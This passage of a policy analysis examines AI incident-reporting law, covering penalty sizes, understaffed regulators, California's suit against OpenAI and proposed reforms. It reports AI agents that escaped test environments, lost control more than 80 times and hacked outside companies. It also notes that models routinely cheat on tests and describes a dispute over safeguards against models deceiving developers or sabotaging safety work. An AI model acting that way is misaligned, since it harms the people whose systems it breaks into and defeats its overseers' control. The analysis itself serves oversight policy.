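These percentages cannot be applied to AI, because there are far fewer frontier developers than device makers and journalists watch them closely. But in both the device and cyber studies, the worst events were the most likely to go unreported, which is a concern for anyone relying on an AI developer's own judgment of what is serious. No one outside the companies has records for AI agents comparable to patients' medical records, so nobody can yet calculate what share of incidents officials hear about.

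### Who reads the reports

Reports are of little use if the office receiving them cannot understand them or follow them up. Christoph describes the EU's AI Office as significantly underresourced, with only a small unit overseeing general-purpose models with systemic risk. He cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. In 2025, the Commission said the whole AI Office, which also promotes AI research and innovation, had just over 125 staff. The Omnibus has since expanded the office's duties.

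In California, the reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which usually handles wildfires, earthquakes and floods. SB 53 does not require the office to employ anyone who could test a model. It may not need such staff to handle a two-sentence incident notice, but if the notice raised a technical question, it would need its own specialists or help from the federal government.

At $500,000 a day, OpenAI's log review would use up the yearly budget of NIST's advanced-AI centre in 20 days and that of the UK's AI Security Institute in a little over five months. No regulator is going to repeat such a search itself, but officials can realistically check a sample and require the company to pay for the rest.

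### What a company risks by staying silent

The table gives the maximum penalties for a company with revenue of $20 billion a year, which earns about $2.3 million an hour.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Share of a year's revenue | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 705 of the Defense Production Act | $10,000, a year in prison, or both | 0.00005% | 16 seconds |
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.005% | 26 minutes |
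| New York, RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 0.005%, then 0.015% | 26 minutes, then 79 minutes |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | 3% of worldwide turnover (here $600 million) | 3% | 11 days |

Illinois's penalties would have to be 600 times California's to match the EU's. The section 705 figure probably understates the fine a court could impose, because the general federal sentencing rules allow fines of up to $200,000 for an organisation that commits an offence of this class. That is still only about five minutes' revenue. The person who signs the answers is likely to care more about the possibility of prison.

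A developer that considers only money will not report an incident if reporting would cost more than the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught. Suppose reporting would cost $10 million in legal fees, engineers' time and lost customers. Under SB 53, staying silent would be cheaper even if the state were certain to find out, because the maximum fine for one violation is $1 million. Under the AI Act, a 2% chance of detection would be enough to make reporting cheaper if the Commission imposed the maximum fine. If it imposed a tenth of the maximum, the chance would have to be about 17%.

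Real companies have more than fines to consider. Cruise lost its driverless permits in California because of its concealment, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both taken steps towards selling shares to the public, so hiding an incident could lead to a securities case. These risks encourage disclosure, but disclosure can also cost much more than $10 million. After OpenAI acknowledged its part in the breach, it received Iowa's letter, subpoenas from Alabama and California, questions from the European Commission and a lawsuit. Seeing this might well discourage a smaller rival from disclosing.

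### Enforcement so far

The first public test of SB 53 concerned a developer's commitments in its own safety framework, not an incident report. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it classed as high risk for cybersecurity. OpenAI's published safety framework required special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving their developer or sabotaging safety work. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes an allegation by the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, that OpenAI released the model without these safeguards. SB 53 makes a large developer's framework legally binding, so this would be a violation even though the framework was originally voluntary.

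OpenAI replied that the framework required the safeguards only when a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that this model lacked such autonomy. OpenAI had explained its reading in the safety report that accompanied the model, but it conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it relied on proxies because it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for autonomous tasks. Nathan Calvin of Encode thought the wording was unambiguous.

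The dispute was possible only because both sides could argue from published documents. The framework and the safety report were on OpenAI's website, so anyone could compare them. Incident reports and internal-use summaries go to the state in confidence, so no outside group could make a similar complaint about a missing one. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and California had announced no penalty by the time it sued OpenAI over the agents in November.

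Groups like this have no legal powers and can face legal demands themselves. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, said OpenAI had subpoenaed the group in 2025 for all its communications with journalists, lawmakers and former OpenAI employees, according to The Decoder. OpenAI apparently wanted to know whether Elon Musk, who was suing it, was funding its critics.

Most state inquiries have rested on general consumer law. In June 2026 a coalition of 42 attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI about its business practices and their effects on users, according to Lyn's *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general* (2026). The 15 attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI about the hacking on August 3 demanded that it preserve eleven categories of material, including records of earlier intrusions and notes that agents had left for later versions of themselves. They also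 warned that a court could punish it for destroying evidence. Florida has asked a court to stop OpenAI's work on frontier models unless a third party oversees it, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*.

California's case went furthest. The state opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena by October 1. In *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), the California Attorney General took the position that developers are responsible for preventing cyberattacks during testing as well as after release. According to the state's complaint, OpenAI responded to the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The state says OpenAI refused to describe the full set of incidents it knew about. OpenAI's spokesman told the Associated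 Press that the company had worked constructively with the Attorney General's office and that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major laboratory had found.

The complaint's caption cites California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws but not SB 53. The state wants an order requiring safe testing, the surrender of profits and civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the penalties would total $400,000, less than one day of OpenAI's log review costs. But California courts have sometimes counted a violation for every customer who received a misleading statement, as in a 1973 case about encyclopedia salesmen. Because ChatGPT is so widely used, that method could produce a very large penalty. The state's best route to a serious penalty is therefore OpenAI's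 statements to customers rather than its failure to tell officials something.

### Repairs and their objections

GovAI's September brief makes seven recommendations to legislators. Arnold and Llerena, at the Institute for Law and AI, want agencies to have the power to write detailed rules and to investigate. The objections are that such measures would cost too much, overwhelm officials with paperwork and discourage companies from testing their models.

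GovAI wants the law to specify what data developers must keep. Storing the data would be cheap compared with searching it. At typical cloud prices, keeping 50 petabytes would cost roughly $50,000 a month in the cheapest archive storage and $1 million a month in ordinary storage. OpenAI's search costs that much every two days, partly because it has to reconstruct each month's activity afterwards. Records that identified each agent when it acted would make later searches cheaper. Security is a stronger objection than cost, because thieves would want a complete archive of what escaped agents did, including working exploits. The rules would therefore have to require developers to protect the archive as well as keep it.

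**Near misses and internal use.** GovAI would extend reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) also counts events that could have caused harm but did not as incidents, though it notes that no definition was generally accepted as of July 2025. The obvious risk is that officials would receive more reports than they could handle. BIS estimated in 2024 that at most 15 companies would exceed its thresholds. If each of them lost control of its agents 80 times a year, officials would receive 1,200 reports, or about five each working day. A small, competent office could manage that. By comparison, the FDA was receiving around 3,600 device reports a day in the period that Everhart and colleagues studied.

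The number of reports would grow quickly if the law also covered every attempt to cheat on a test, since models do this routinely. GovAI's recommendation is workable only with a minimum threshold for reporting, such as an agent getting outside its test environment or a safeguard failing when an agent tried to bypass it. Officials could adjust the threshold after seeing the first year's reports, which is one of the better arguments for the rulemaking power.

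**Independent investigation.** Under GovAI's proposal, sufficiently serious incidents and near misses would lead to an independent investigation. The investigators would set the scope, so a company could not exclude its own safeguards as OpenAI did with METR and Redwood. Few people have the skills for this work, and many of them have worked with the companies. Six months of log review at OpenAI's rate would cost about $90 million. That is under half a percent of annual revenue for a company earning $20 billion a year, but more than twice the annual revenue of a start-up earning $40 million, which state incident laws also cover. For small developers, investigators could review only the weeks around the incident, but they might miss relevant earlier events.

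A safe harbour promises a company lighter treatment if it reports candidly and early. American aviation has used one since the 1970s. Pilots and others send accounts of near misses to NASA, which removes identifying details. The aviation regulator generally does not fine or suspend someone for an inadvertent violation if they reported it within ten days, but the protection excludes crimes and accidents. A similar rule for AI could protect a company that discovered and reported an open connection in a test environment that was meant to be sealed, but leave it fully liable if its agents broke into another company.

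The case for a safe harbour is stronger after California's lawsuit, which quotes OpenAI's admission of more than 80 losses of control. Other developers' lawyers will have noticed that the company itself supplied the number. The safe harbour should limit how officials use the report but leave them free to prove the facts in other ways, because protection for the underlying conduct could shield a developer that had neglected basic precautions. IAPS pairs safe harbours with sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting. This seems right, because without the sanctions a company could earn the protection by sending a bland account and risk no penalty.

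**Deterred testing.** The 15 attorneys general asked OpenAI to stop all internal evaluations that prompt its models to attempt advanced hacking until it could show that it could run them safely. Their caution is understandable, but developers and governments also use those evaluations to find out what the models can do. If reporting an escape leads to demands like this, a company can reduce its exposure by testing less. Arnold and Llerena propose minimum requirements for risk assessments to prevent this. The EU's AI Act comes closer to that approach by requiring adversarial testing of models with systemic risk. The American state laws mostly leave the amount of testing to each company's framework, so the concern is serious there.

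Arnold and Llerena want officials to have a narrowly limited rulemaking power to revise the definition of an incident and the contents of a report as they learn what matters. Developers can fairly object that their duties would change, but a rule with a comment period is more predictable than the current dispute over what "materially increased catastrophic risk" means. New York's office will have some of this power from January 2027, while California's will not, so it should be possible to compare the two.

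Investigative powers would let officials ask about what a short notice leaves out. California's Attorney General already had such powers, but by the state's account they produced very little in the weeks before it sued. The state can also seek answers through the lawsuit by demanding documents and questioning witnesses under oath, but that will be slow. In the meantime, the state's position depends a good deal on whether OpenAI has kept the logs from May and June, and SB 53 does not say how long a developer must keep them.
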